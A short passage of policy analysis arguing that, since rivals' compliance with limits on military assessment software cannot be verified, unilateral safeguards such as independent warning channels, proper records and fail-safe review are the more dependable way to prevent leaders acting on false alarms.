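The sceptics have a better case against limits on assessment software. A government may believe that faster or more sensitive warning gives it an edge, and it could not know whether its rival had accepted the same limits. The more dependable measures at that stage are those a country would want whatever its rivals do. An independent warning channel, proper records and a fail-safe review reduce the chance that its own leaders will act on a false alarm.
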